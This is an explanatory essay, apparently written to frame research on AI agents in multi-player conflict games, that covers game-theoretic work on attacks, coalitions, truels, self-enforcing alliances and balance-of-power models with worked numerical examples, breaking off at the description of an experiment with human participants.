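# Cooperation and conquest among several AI agents when players can attack one another

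## What a third player and the power to attack change

In many competitive games, players can attack one another, which here means making a move that takes another player's resources, disables it or removes it from the game, usually at some loss or risk to the attacker. They can also bargain and form coalitions, groups that coordinate their moves against the other players or to exclude them. Economists and political scientists use such games to study war and the seizure of power. AI researchers use them to study what artificial agents do when a player can win either by cooperation or by conquest, which means attacking until its rivals are gone or can no longer resist. Two players need only consider each other, but when there is a third, the value of an attack also depends on what the bystander does. A player that could beat any single rival may lose to two of them together.

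### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player is anything that chooses consistently enough for an analyst to describe it as preferring some outcomes to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want the word to cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person. A computer program also fits the definition. A payoff is the number that records how highly a player ranks an outcome. A strategy is a plan that gives a move for every point where the player might have to act.

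A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. This is a weak test because an equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose B owns two units of grain and A can seize one. B announces that it will answer any seizure with a raid that makes each side lose three units. If A leaves the grain alone, neither player can do better by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A did seize the grain, B would still have one unit, and raiding would leave it two units in debt, so B would not raid.

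A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules such plans out because it requires that no player would want to change its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Analysts find it by working backwards from the last move. In the grain example, B would give way, so A seizes the unit.

### Why two players have a safe strategy and three may not

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. The best result that one side can guarantee itself is also the worst that the other side can force on it, as a simplified version of an example in the encyclopedia shows. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three equally sound bridges, and a hunter waits at one of them. If the fugitive picks a bridge at random, it has a two-in-three chance of escaping wherever the hunter waits, even if the hunter knows the fugitive is choosing at random. If the hunter picks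 at random, the fugitive cannot raise its chance above two in three.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that these two figures are equal in every finite two-player zero-sum game if the players may randomise. Each side therefore has a strategy that guarantees it a known average result whatever the opponent does. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that part of this carries over to two-player games that are not zero-sum. Each player can still work out a guaranteed minimum payoff by treating the other as purely hostile, and no Nash equilibrium gives it less than that.

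AI researchers have long measured progress on two-player zero-sum games. These games are convenient, partly because of the safe strategy, but they are also unusual. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a test in which very few randomly generated two-player games were close to zero-sum.

With a third player, the guarantee fails even when the payoffs still sum to zero. In a game of odd one out, three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, it pays each of them one coin, and if all three match, nobody pays. When everyone flips a fair coin, each player averages zero, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But if two players secretly share one coin flip and always show the same face, the third fails to match them half the time and loses two coins, for an average loss of one coin per round. It cannot reduce that loss by changing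 its own play. The loss comes entirely from the other two coordinating, because the same strategy breaks even when they flip independently.

*Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) classifies all symmetric zero-sum games with three players and two moves each. In some of these games, a lone player can force a result of zero against any coalition. In others, the other two players can push the lone player's result below zero. Sometimes they must coordinate their random choices to do this, as in odd one out, but in other games they can do it even when each randomises separately.

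A second difficulty can arise even without coalitions. Each player may follow an equilibrium strategy, yet their strategies together may not form an equilibrium. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) illustrates this with lemonade sellers who want to stand as far apart as possible around a ring. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are many equilibria. With three sellers and twelve places numbered like a clock, one seller may take 12, expecting the others at 4 and 8, while another takes 1, expecting the others at 5 and 9. These two sellers end up side by side, although each followed an equilibrium plan. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

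Equilibrium strategies can still be useful with three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports good results for an agent that played an exact equilibrium strategy in three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker. But good results against particular opponents don't guarantee good results against all opponents, and the paper warns against generalising from one small game.

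### The social dilemma

The two partners in odd one out share an interest in exploiting the third player. Game theorists call a game mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects can each confess or stay silent. Each serves two years if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten.

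The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the four payoffs. Each player gets the reward, *R*, when both cooperate (here, by staying silent) and the punishment, *P*, when both defect (by confessing). When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, *T*, and the other player gets the sucker's payoff, *S*. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two suspects who both reason correctly serve five years instead of two.

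Greed is the pull of *T* over *R*, the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner. Fear is the pull of *P* over *S*, the wish not to be the only one who cooperated. A social dilemma is any situation in which greed, fear or both draw each player away from cooperation that would leave all of them better off. Attacks can have the same two motives. A player may attack a peaceful neighbour to take its land, or attack because it expects the neighbour to attack first, and an observer who sees only the attack cannot tell which.

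This kind of dilemma can arise in a zero-sum game once there are three players, because two allies who would both gain from attacking the third may each prefer that the other do the fighting.

### When an attack pays

The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models war as a costly lottery, and his model reduces to one comparison. A player that cares only about its average result should attack if

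*p* × *V* − *c* > what peace gives it,

where *p* is its chance of winning, *V* is the value of the prize and *c* is the cost of the attack.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so a side offered only $20 would do better to fight. But its opponent also expects only $30 from war, so it would do better to raise the offer to $35 and keep $65. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war. Such splits exist because war is costly, and Fearon's puzzle is why rational states ever fail to agree on one.

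Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, argue that war between rational actors requires at least one side to expect a net gain from fighting and something to prevent a bargain. One of the possible obstacles they list arises only with three or more parties. For example, three equally strong countries might share 90 units of resources, with any two able to defeat the third while losing 5 units each. In any division, at least one country holds 30 or more, so the other two hold at most 60 between them. If those two attacked the first, they would have 90 − 10 = 80. Any treaty therefore leaves some pair with a reason to break it, even when everyone has full information, the resources divide easily and the bargaining process makes agreements enforceable.

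Relative strength mainly affects *p*, the attacker's chance of winning, while a third party can change *p*, the attacker's share of the prize and the cost *c* all at once. In the $100 example, an ally might raise the attacker's chance from 0.5 to 0.9 but ask for half the prize. The attack is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 20 = $25, less than without the ally. If the ally also bears half of the cost, the attack is worth $35. A third party that joins the defender lowers *p*. One that stays out may be waiting to attack a weakened winner, and the attacker has to count that risk as part of *c*.

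Retaliation also belongs in *c*. As Jackson and Morelli read the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, only the fear of retaliation keeps anyone in the state of nature from grabbing what others have. That fear depends on someone surviving who can hit back, so an attacker that can eliminate its victim has less to fear than one that only robs it, unless the victim has friends who could retaliate.

Changing only the scoring rule can reverse a player's decision about whether to attack. Suppose a player holds 40 points against a rival's 60, and an attack would use up 10 points for a 0.3 chance of taking all 100. The attack is worth 20 points on average. If players keep the points they hold, peace is worth 40, so the player should not attack. Under a winner-take-all rule, peace leaves the player in second place, which is worth nothing, so the attack becomes attractive.

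Having many rounds left makes peace more valuable and gives others time to retaliate, but it also gives a conqueror longer to enjoy what it has taken. The most important factor is whether the players know when the game will end. If they do, they can expect betrayal in the last round, because nobody can punish it afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Nash observed that when there is no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player threatens to defect for ever after a single betrayal. He was commenting on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Although backward reasoning implies defecting in every round, the pair did not do so, and Nash doubted that people could reason back through a hundred moves.

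### Players of strength 3, 4 and 5

Jackson and Morelli's three countries are equal. Suppose instead that three players have strengths 3, 4 and 5, and that the side with the greater total strength always wins a fight. The player of strength 5 can beat either rival one-on-one, but the other two have a combined strength of 7 and can beat it together. Any two of the three players can defeat the third.

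If a fourth player with strength 10 joins, it can beat any pair of the others, since even 4 and 5 make only 9. All three together have 12 and can stop it, but only if they all fight. If the fourth player's strength is 13, no alliance can stop it, so an increase in the strongest player's strength from 10 to 13 matters more than one from 5 to 10. A player stronger than all its rivals combined is called a dominant player.

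*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies who will join whom, and who will be left at the end, in a society where nobody can make binding political commitments. It gives each individual a level of power and looks for a ruling group that can defeat any challenger without falling apart itself. The need to stay together makes the problem hard. The players of strength 3 and 4 can jointly remove the player of strength 5, but the player of strength 3 has to consider that the player of strength 4 could then remove it.

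### Promises and dispositions

The answer depends on whether the players can make binding agreements, which the rules of the game force them to keep. If the player of strength 4 could bind itself never to attack its partner, the player of strength 3 could join it without fearing an attack from it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect the payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how little such messages can achieve. Even if the two suspects meet beforehand and swear to stay silent, each still does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Having one suspect choose first while the other watches doesn't help either, because the second would confess even after seeing the first stay silent. The first can predict this, and so confesses too.

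Cheap talk can still help players who want the same thing and only need to agree on how to get it, because nobody gains by ignoring the message. For example, two players who each want to attack the third, but only together, may just need to agree on the target and the date. Without binding agreements, talk may therefore be enough to start an alliance but do nothing to protect its weaker member afterwards.

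A player's behaviour can also result from its situation rather than its character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the prisoners' situation traps them whatever their psychology, and gives an example in which two unselfish saints face the same dilemma. One wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogota. An aid agency sets its donations so that each saint does better by naming her own city, although both would do better if each named the other's.

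In the $100 example, an AI agent that holds $50 and declines a war worth $30 on average does what a ruthless player would do. If it holds only $20, declining the same war costs it $10 on average, so its restraint is better evidence of a disposition against attacking, provided that it understood the odds. But the experimenter controls only the score. If the agent also gives weight to something else, such as not harming others, its true payoffs differ from those in the experimenter's table.

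## Theory: three-player duels and why the strongest may lose

A truel is a duel among three players. Each player has a fixed probability of hitting its target, called its hit rate. A player who is hit is out, and the last one left wins. The most accurate player can be the most likely to lose, even though its rivals don't join forces. In the earlier example, by contrast, the player of strength 5 loses only if its two rivals join forces.

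The versions differ mainly in who fires when. In a sequential truel, the players take turns firing in a fixed order. In a random-order truel, a randomly chosen survivor fires each shot. In a simultaneous truel, everyone fires at once. Many versions also let a player pass by firing into the air.

Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces the three-player duel to a 1946 puzzle encyclopedia by Kinnaird. Larson and Moser restated and solved the puzzle in 1948. The economist Martin Shubik proposed the random-order version in 1954, in a piece on whether the fittest necessarily survive, and coined the word "truel" in the 1960s. Marc Kilgour then applied game theory to the puzzle. In *The simultaneous truel* (1971), he found that in many cases the game has a single equilibrium, in which the poorest shot has the best chance of surviving. He turned to the sequential version in 1975.

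### Missing on purpose

Suppose the three players have hit rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and fire in that order, with unlimited ammunition. Flitney and Abbott work through this case in *Quantum two and three person duels* before turning to a quantum version of the game.

Suppose first that the weakest player passes. The middle player should then fire at the strongest, who never misses and will otherwise shoot the middle player next. The strongest would rather be left facing the weakest, who hits one time in three, than the middle player, who hits two times in three. So after one round only the weakest and one other player are left, and the weakest has the first shot.

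Call the weakest player's chance of winning a duel against the middle player *w*. It can hit at once, with probability 1/3, or both can miss, with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the duel starts again. So *w* = 1/3 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 3/7. Against the strongest player it gets only one shot, so its chance is 1/3. The middle player hits the strongest two times in three, and the chances of winning the whole game are therefore:

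- weakest: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%
- middle: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or about 38%
- strongest: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or about 22%

If the weakest player fires at the strongest instead and hits, the middle player shoots next, and the weakest player's chance of winning falls to 1/7. If it misses, its chance is 25/63, the same as if it had passed. Its overall chance is therefore 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%. Firing at the middle player is worse. If the shot hits, the strongest player shoots next and never misses, so the weakest player can win only if its own shot misses. Its overall chance is 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or about 26%. With either target, the weakest player is more likely to win after a miss than after a hit.

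This happens for two reasons. First, the two stronger players are each other's main threat, so neither shoots at the weakest while the other is alive. Second, passing gives the weakest player the first shot in the duel that follows. The strongest player has to survive a shot from each rival before it can win.

The weakest player's chances depend on its strategy. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, simulated sequential truels in which the strongest player never missed. They tested many combinations of hit rates for the other two players and ran each combination a million times. The weakest player was the most likely to survive over a far wider range of hit rates when it passed than when it fired at the strongest. When it picked a target at random, that range was narrow.

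### When the rules change

The same three players have very different chances of winning under other rules. This table gives each player's chance if all of them choose their best available target.

| Rules | Weakest (1/3) | Middle (2/3) | Strongest (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest, middle, strongest; passing allowed | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Same order; no passing | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| Weakest, strongest, middle; passing allowed | 33% | 0% | 67% |
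| Random order | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| All fire at once | 78% | 0% | 15% |

A ban on passing mostly helps the middle player, because the weakest now has to fire at the strongest on its behalf. If the strongest player fires before the middle one, it removes its main threat at once and then has to survive only a single shot from the weakest. In the simultaneous version the weakest player does best of all. The strongest player is sure to hit the middle one, both rivals are firing at the strongest, and nobody is firing at the weakest. (In the remaining 7% of cases nobody survives.)

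When the firing order is random, passing no longer secures the weakest player the first shot in the duel, so it does better to fire at the strongest. Whether this makes it the favourite depends on the hit rates. In Shubik's example the rates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and Ferguson gives the chances of winning as 30%, 33% and 37% respectively, so the weaker the player, the better its chance. With rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the gaps in skill are wider and the strongest player is the favourite.

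Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, show how the players come to gang up on the strongest without any agreement. In their example, the players have hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and shoot in random order. Suppose that at first the strongest and middle players both fire at the weakest, who fires at the middle player. The strongest then wins 58% of the time and the weakest only 7%. The weakest can improve its chances a little by switching to the strongest. The middle player then gains by doing the same, and the strongest responds by switching from the weakest to the middle player. At that point nobody can gain by changing targets, and the chances of winning are 29% for the strongest, 35% for the middle and 36% for the weakest. The two weaker players might look like allies because they fire at the same target, but each has chosen that target only because it is best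 for itself.

If being weak protects a player, players might choose to be weak. Ferguson lets the players of a random-order truel choose their own hit rates, one after another. The first to choose picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks a rate just below 0.5, which gives that player the best chance of winning, 5/12. But in a sequential version where the weakest fires first and the strongest last, the first two to choose pick rates of about 0.20 and 0.47, and the third does best with a perfect hit rate, which wins 42% of the time.

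A player who is much stronger than the others can be the most likely to win even when both target it. Suppose the hit rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the weakest player fires first. The middle player shoots so poorly that the weakest should fire at the strongest instead of passing. Even with both rivals firing at it, the strongest player wins about 65% of the time. Its position is similar to that of the dominant player of strength 13, whom no alliance could stop.

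Adding players hurts the most accurate shooter. Amengual and Toral simulated random-order games in which every player fires at its strongest opponent and hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three players, those with perfect aim won most often. With four, the most successful hit rate was about 0.45, and it fell as more players were added. Amengual and Toral assumed the targeting rule, and their simulations don't show that it is the best one in larger games.

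Limited ammunition can also change the advice to pass, because a player who waits too long may run out of chances to shoot. Flitney and Abbott point out that when the number of rounds is fixed, there may come a point when the weakest player should help the middle one remove the strongest, particularly if the middle player is a poor shot.

### An equilibrium in which the strongest usually wins

Most results about truels assume stationary strategies, in which a player's choice depends on who is still alive and not on who has shot at whom. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that a stationary equilibrium exists for duels among any number of players when players cannot pass, and leaves strategies that depend on the past as an open problem. In the three-player game with passing, such strategies can reverse the usual result.

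In one example, the players have hit rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The middle player fires first, then the strongest, then the weakest. Three passes in a row end the game with no winner. In the stationary equilibrium, the middle player fires at the strongest immediately. The weakest wins 81% of the time, the middle player 17% and the strongest 2%.

In a second equilibrium, the two stronger players both pass. The weakest player then has to shoot, because a third pass would leave it with nothing. It fires at the middle player 82% of the time and at the strongest otherwise. If it hits the middle player, the strongest shoots the weakest and wins. The weakest takes this risk because the middle player, if it survives, fires at the strongest 45% of the time, which could leave the weakest with the first shot in a duel. In this equilibrium, the weakest player wins 8% of the time, the middle player 17%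 and the strongest 75%.

The middle player has exactly the same chance in both equilibria, so it has no reason to prefer either. But its choice to fire or pass at the start moves most of the prize from one rival to the other.

This second equilibrium is delicate because the players must remember who fired at whom and randomise in exact proportions, and the weakest player must lose out if everyone keeps passing. Under the three-pass rule, it doesn't exist when the weakest player fires first, as in the 25/63 example. If the game ends only when everyone passes for ever, equilibria that favour the strongest exist for every firing order, provided the weakest player is a good enough shot. So survival of the weakest depends on both the players' hit rates and which equilibrium they expect.

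### Can everyone hold fire?

Suppose all three players are perfect shots who take turns. Anyone who shoots a rival becomes the only target left for the survivor, who fires next. Flitney and Abbott conclude that with unlimited rounds, nobody wants to shoot first and all three survive. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes a related point from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that an opponent who cares only about survival has no reason to shoot a player who passes.

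A known last round undermines this peace. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study three-player duels with a fixed number of rounds and players who never miss. Each player wants first to survive and second to have as few surviving opponents as possible. Under these assumptions, everyone holding fire throughout is never an equilibrium. In a single round where all three choose simultaneously whether to fire, a player can remove one opponent without risk if the other two hold fire. With several rounds, the simultaneous game has no survivors in equilibrium.

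Bossert and colleagues then use cooperative game theory to analyse what groups of players could achieve in the same games if they could make enforceable agreements. An outcome is in the core if no player or group could break away and get something better for all its members. In the simultaneous game, the survival of all three players is in the core for any number of rounds, even when the equilibrium analysis predicts no survivors.

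The two tests give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how the other players behave. In the equilibrium test, everyone else's plan is fixed, so a player who considers shooting can count on the others to keep holding fire. The core test is based on what a player or group can secure even against hostile outsiders. A lone player can't be sure of surviving, because another might shoot it at the same moment. Two players also can't guarantee that both will survive, because the third could shoot one of them.

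This argument fails when the players take turns. The first player can agree with another to shoot the third before its turn, and both prefer that to leaving all three alive. Universal survival is therefore not in the core of the sequential game, so even cooperative analysis supports holding fire only when the victim could have fired back.

Bossert and colleagues think restraint may be plausible in the simultaneous game, even without enforcement, if several rounds remain and the players can communicate. A player who breaks the truce alone removes one rival and then faces the other in a duel, in which both fire and die. That threat disappears in the last round because no duel can follow.

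### What the truel leaves out

Winning a fight in a truel doesn't make a player stronger, whereas a conqueror that takes territory, money or computers usually ends up stronger. Amengual and Toral study a random-order truel in which the players hold opinions and try to convert each other. A beaten player joins the winner's side and takes on the winner's hit rate. With hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest opinion wins 38.6% of the time, the middle one 37.8% and the weakest 23.4%. In the ordinary game with the same rates, the weakest player was the most likely to win. Waiting while the others fight is much less attractive if the winner absorbs the loser.

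The basic truel also does not allow bargaining, although the players may have something to gain from it. In the 25/63 example, if the weakest player fires at the strongest instead of passing, its chance of winning falls by 16/189, but the middle player's rises by 30/189. If the two could share the prize, the middle player could compensate the weakest and still gain. But a truel has only one winner, and once the strongest player was gone, the middle player would have no reason to keep a promise to the weakest.

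## Theory: which alliances form between unequal players

Many conflicts, unlike a truel, can leave several survivors, so an alliance may outlast its first victory. Whether it does depends on what its members could do to one another once their common enemy is gone.

### Coalitions that hold together

In the model from *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, each player has a fixed strength, and any group with more than half of the total strength can permanently eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then split again, with a group now needing more than half of the remaining strength. Winners lose nothing by fighting, and players cannot make binding promises. Each player wants first to be among the final survivors, and second to hold a large share of their combined strength, because that share determines how much of the spoils it receives.

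An alliance in this world is safe to join only if it is self-enforcing, which means that no stable group of its own members would gain by breaking it up. The definition is recursive because it judges the stability of one group by the stability of smaller groups inside it. The analyst therefore starts with the smallest groups and works up:

- A single player is always self-enforcing, because it has no partner who could turn on it.
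- A larger coalition is self-enforcing if no self-enforcing group inside it holds more than half of the coalition's strength.

The final survivors are the weakest self-enforcing coalition that holds more than half of everyone's strength. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone survives.

The three players from the earlier example, called 3, 4 and 5 after their strengths, have a total strength of 12, so a winning group needs more than 6. Every pair has that much, but no single player does. But if players 3 and 4 eliminated player 5, player 4 would hold 4 of the remaining 7, which is more than half, and could then eliminate player 3. Player 5 could likewise eliminate its partner after either of the other two attacks, because it would hold 5 of 8 with player 3 or 5 of 9 with player 4. Every attack therefore needs the help of a player who would be eliminated next, and because that player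 refuses, all three survive.

The coalition of three is stable only because any two of its members would be unstable on their own. If players 3 and 4 could make a binding agreement, their alliance would be safe, so they would eliminate player 5.

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, purges stop as soon as the survivors form a self-enforcing coalition, as three players of roughly similar strength do. Their follow-up paper recounts the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that purges would go much further, because the members of a junta would tend to exclude one another until one man remained.

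When players are almost equally strong, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing. A group of four, five or six contains three players who hold more than half of its strength, and those three can remove the rest and stay together. In a group of seven, all the players survive because three are too few to win, and any winning group of four, five or six would itself break up.

The prediction changes when players are exactly equal, because two players of equal strength cannot remove each other. If three players have strengths of 4, 4 and 4, any two can safely eliminate the third, but with strengths of 3.9, 4 and 4.1, all three survive. Predictions that depend on such small differences are a poor guide when players can only estimate one another's strength.

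The model also assumes that players look more than one fight ahead. If player 4 thinks only about the next fight, it will help player 5 eliminate player 3 and then lose to player 5.

### Adding a fourth player

Suppose a player of strength 10 joins the game between players 3, 4 and 5. The total is now 22, so a winning group needs more than 11. The three weaker players have 12 together, and they can trust one another for the reasons already given. Nobody can safely side with player 10, because even in a coalition with both player 4 and player 5, it would hold 10 of 19, more than half, and could then eliminate its partners. So the three weaker players unite and eliminate player 10.

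If the newcomer instead has strength 13, it has more than half of the total of 25, so it is a dominant player and eliminates the other three.

The outcome for other strengths is less obvious:

| Strength of the fourth player | Total strength | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | 18 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 10 | 22 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 12 | 24 | all four |
| 13 | 25 | 13 alone |

If the newcomer has strength 2, any three of the four players could win and then stay together. The players with strengths 2, 3 and 4 ally and leave out the player with strength 5, because each has a larger share of a weak trio than of a strong one. If the newcomer has strength 6, the other three ally against it for the same reason. If it has strength 12, it holds exactly half of the total, so neither it nor the other three together can win. Anyone who joined it would be unable to resist it afterwards, so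 nobody attacks.

Extra strength therefore hurts the newcomer until it reaches half of the total. A player of strength 10 would be better off if it could discard 8 of it, much as a truel player may do best to choose a low hit rate. A player growing from 10 towards 13 also gives its rivals a reason to attack before it reaches 13, which is the logic of preventive war.

### When strength can change hands

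Player 10 cannot save itself in this model partly because it cannot give away any of its strength. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) let countries give away resources, which are both their strength and what they fight over. A group with more than half of all resources can seize the rest. Leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first, so they won't let a partner acquire more than half, since that partner could then seize theirs.

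States can survive in such a system and still lose resources, so the theory uses two definitions of stability. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable when no state could lose its sovereignty. Resource stability also requires that wealth and power shift only when some economies do better than others.

Players 3, 4 and 5 have the first kind of stability without the second. Suppose players 4 and 5 threaten player 3. Player 3 can give one unit to player 5, which changes their holdings from 3, 4 and 5 to 2, 4 and 6. Player 5 now has exactly half of the 12 units, and it could not have gained more by attacking, because player 4 would not have let it go above half. The other two hold the remaining half between them, which is enough to block an attack but not to make one, so player 3 is safe. Player 3 gives to the strongest player because bringing player 4 up to half would take two units instead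 of one.

*Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010), a survey of formal models, gives the general results. A distribution of resources is stable only if one country holds exactly half of them. Every country can count on surviving if and only if all of them are essential, meaning that each belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose if any member left.

By this test, player 10 is safe, because it and player 3 together have 13 of the 22 units and neither could win alone. If players 3, 4 and 5 threaten player 10, it can offer 6 units to player 5, which brings player 5 to exactly half of the total. Player 5 could not safely have gained more than that by attacking. Player 10 keeps 4 units and survives, whereas with fixed strengths its rivals would have eliminated it.

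A small country may have less protection. If a country with one unit joins players with 3, 4 and 5 units, a winning coalition needs more than 6.5 of the 13 units. Any two of the original three have enough, and the newcomer's one unit cannot turn a losing coalition into a winning one. The others don't need it as an ally, so they have no strategic reason to defend it.

No world government enforces treaties, so Niou and Ordeshook, in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model conflict with no outside mechanism to enforce agreements. Bloch describes a later model of theirs in which countries answer threats with counter-threats, without limit, and again a country survives if and only if it is essential.

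Transferable strength also makes victory more dangerous for the winners. If players 3, 4 and 5 seized player 10's resources and player 5 took seven of the ten units, player 5 would hold 12 of the 22 total units and could conquer its partners. With fixed strengths, those partners would have been safe after the same victory.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Political scientists call joining others against the strongest player "balancing" and joining the strongest player "bandwagoning". In the fixed-strength example, player 10 might offer player 5 an alliance. Together they would have 15 of the total strength of 22 and could eliminate players 3 and 4, but player 10 would then eliminate player 5. Player 5 survives if it sides with players 3 and 4 instead, so it should balance.

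Joining the strongest player can be safe if other partners join too. When the newcomer has strength 6, it could form a stable coalition with players 3 and 4, whose combined strength is 7 and who could therefore restrain it. Players 3 and 4 would still prefer player 5 as their third partner, because player 5 would take a smaller share of the spoils.

The alliance against player 10 has little strength to spare. If player 4 deserts to player 10, players 3 and 5 have a combined strength of only 8 against 14. They cannot win, so each may try to join player 10 in the hope of being attacked last. Nobody gains by deserting first if the others stay loyal, since player 10 will eventually turn on the deserter. But a player who expects someone else to desert has less reason to stay. Player 10 could exploit this by making each of its rivals doubt the others.

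A dominant player such as player 13 does not need to create such doubts, and it does not need helpers either if it is certain to win and fighting causes it no losses. If fighting does cause losses, it can reduce them by recruiting player 5 against the other two. Player 5 may agree even if it expects player 13 to attack it later, because refusing would bring the attack sooner. A later attack gives player 5 more time, and the game may end before it comes. Player 10 has to offer its helpers more, because they have a safe alternative for as long as the alliance against player 10 holds.

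### What an alliance costs its members

The larger side always wins in these examples, but in many conflicts greater strength only improves the odds. Two players then must judge whether fighting together improves their odds enough. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, found that two of three players with given strengths will ally against the third only if combining strength has increasing returns, and that the weaker players then tend to ally against the strongest.

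To see why, suppose first that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Player 3 has a 3/12 chance alone. If it allies with player 4, they have a 7/12 chance together. If they win and then fight each other for the prize, player 3 wins 3/7 of the time, so its overall chance is still 3/12, the same as without the alliance.

Now suppose that each side's chance is proportional to the square of its strength, so that 7 units together count for more than 3 and 4 separately. The winning allies still fight each other for the prize, at full strength. Each player's overall chance of ending up with it is then:

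| Alliance | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| 3 and 5 | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| 4 and 5 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Players 3 and 4 each do best with the other as an ally, so they unite against player 5, even though both know that they will fight each other afterwards and that player 4 will probably win. In the model where the larger side always wins, player 3 refuses this alliance because player 4 would certainly eliminate it afterwards. Here player 3 has a 36% chance of beating player 4, which makes the alliance worthwhile.

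An ally may also hold back in the fight. In a Tullock contest, players choose how much to spend, and each side's chance of winning is its share of all spending. Everyone loses what they spend, even the winner. If three equal players compete for a prize of 450 tokens, in equilibrium each spends 100, wins a third of the time and gains 50 on average.

If two of them ally and agree to split the prize equally, each fights for only 225. Each also benefits from every token the other spends, so each has a reason to free-ride by leaving the spending to the partner. In equilibrium, the allies spend 50 between them while the outsider still spends 100, so the allies win only a third of the time. Each ally gains 50 on average, the same as alone, while the outsider's average gain rises from 50 to 200.

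Bloch reports similar results from several three-player models, including those of Skaperdas and of Esteban and Sákovics. Two players gain nothing by allying unless fighting together makes them more effective. Kai Konrad, an economist who studies contests, called this the paradox of alliance formation. Allying is even less attractive if the allies have to fight each other over the prize after winning it, because victory is then worth less to them and they have even less reason to commit resources to it.

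Free-riding also has the advantage of reducing spending. In the 450-token contest, total spending falls from 300 tokens to 150 when two players ally, which is why the allies are no worse off despite winning less often. Garfinkel (2004) argues that free-riding can be a benefit of an alliance, and that alliances may therefore form even without the increasing returns that Skaperdas found necessary.

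An alliance can discourage free-riding by giving more of the prize to members who spend more. But in models Bloch describes, two alliances of equal size face a prisoner's dilemma. Both adopt this rule and end up worse off than if both had shared the prize equally, because each spends more to beat the other.

In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out the classic theory of alliances between unequal players, which holds that small allies rely on large ones. Bloch gives the United States' share of the burden in NATO as an example. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, reach the opposite conclusion for allies who distrust each other. In their model, rivalry inside the alliance makes members commit more to the fight and free-ride less, which improves their chance of winning. The weaker members commit a larger proportion of their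 resources than the stronger ones do. Which theory fits an alliance may therefore depend on whether its members expect to become enemies afterwards.

Allies also face what political scientists call abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally takes more risks because it expects help. Bloch cites an early count in which only 27% of allies met their commitments, but researchers who later checked the exact conditions in each treaty put the figure closer to 75%.

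The burden of maintaining an alliance can make a promise of help more believable. In a model by the political scientist James Morrow, which Bloch also describes, a country does not know how much a rival's potential ally would lose by going to war. A potential ally that would lose little may take on the burden because it expects to honour the alliance, while one that would lose a lot would never fight and so has no reason to take it on. A would-be attacker that sees an alliance can therefore infer that it will probably face two opponents.

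### An experiment with people

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, tested the 450-token contest on 231 people, mostly students, at the University of Munich. Each participant kept one of three roles throughout. Two roles could form an alliance, and the third was always the outsider. The computer rematched participants after every round so nobody could build a lasting partnership.

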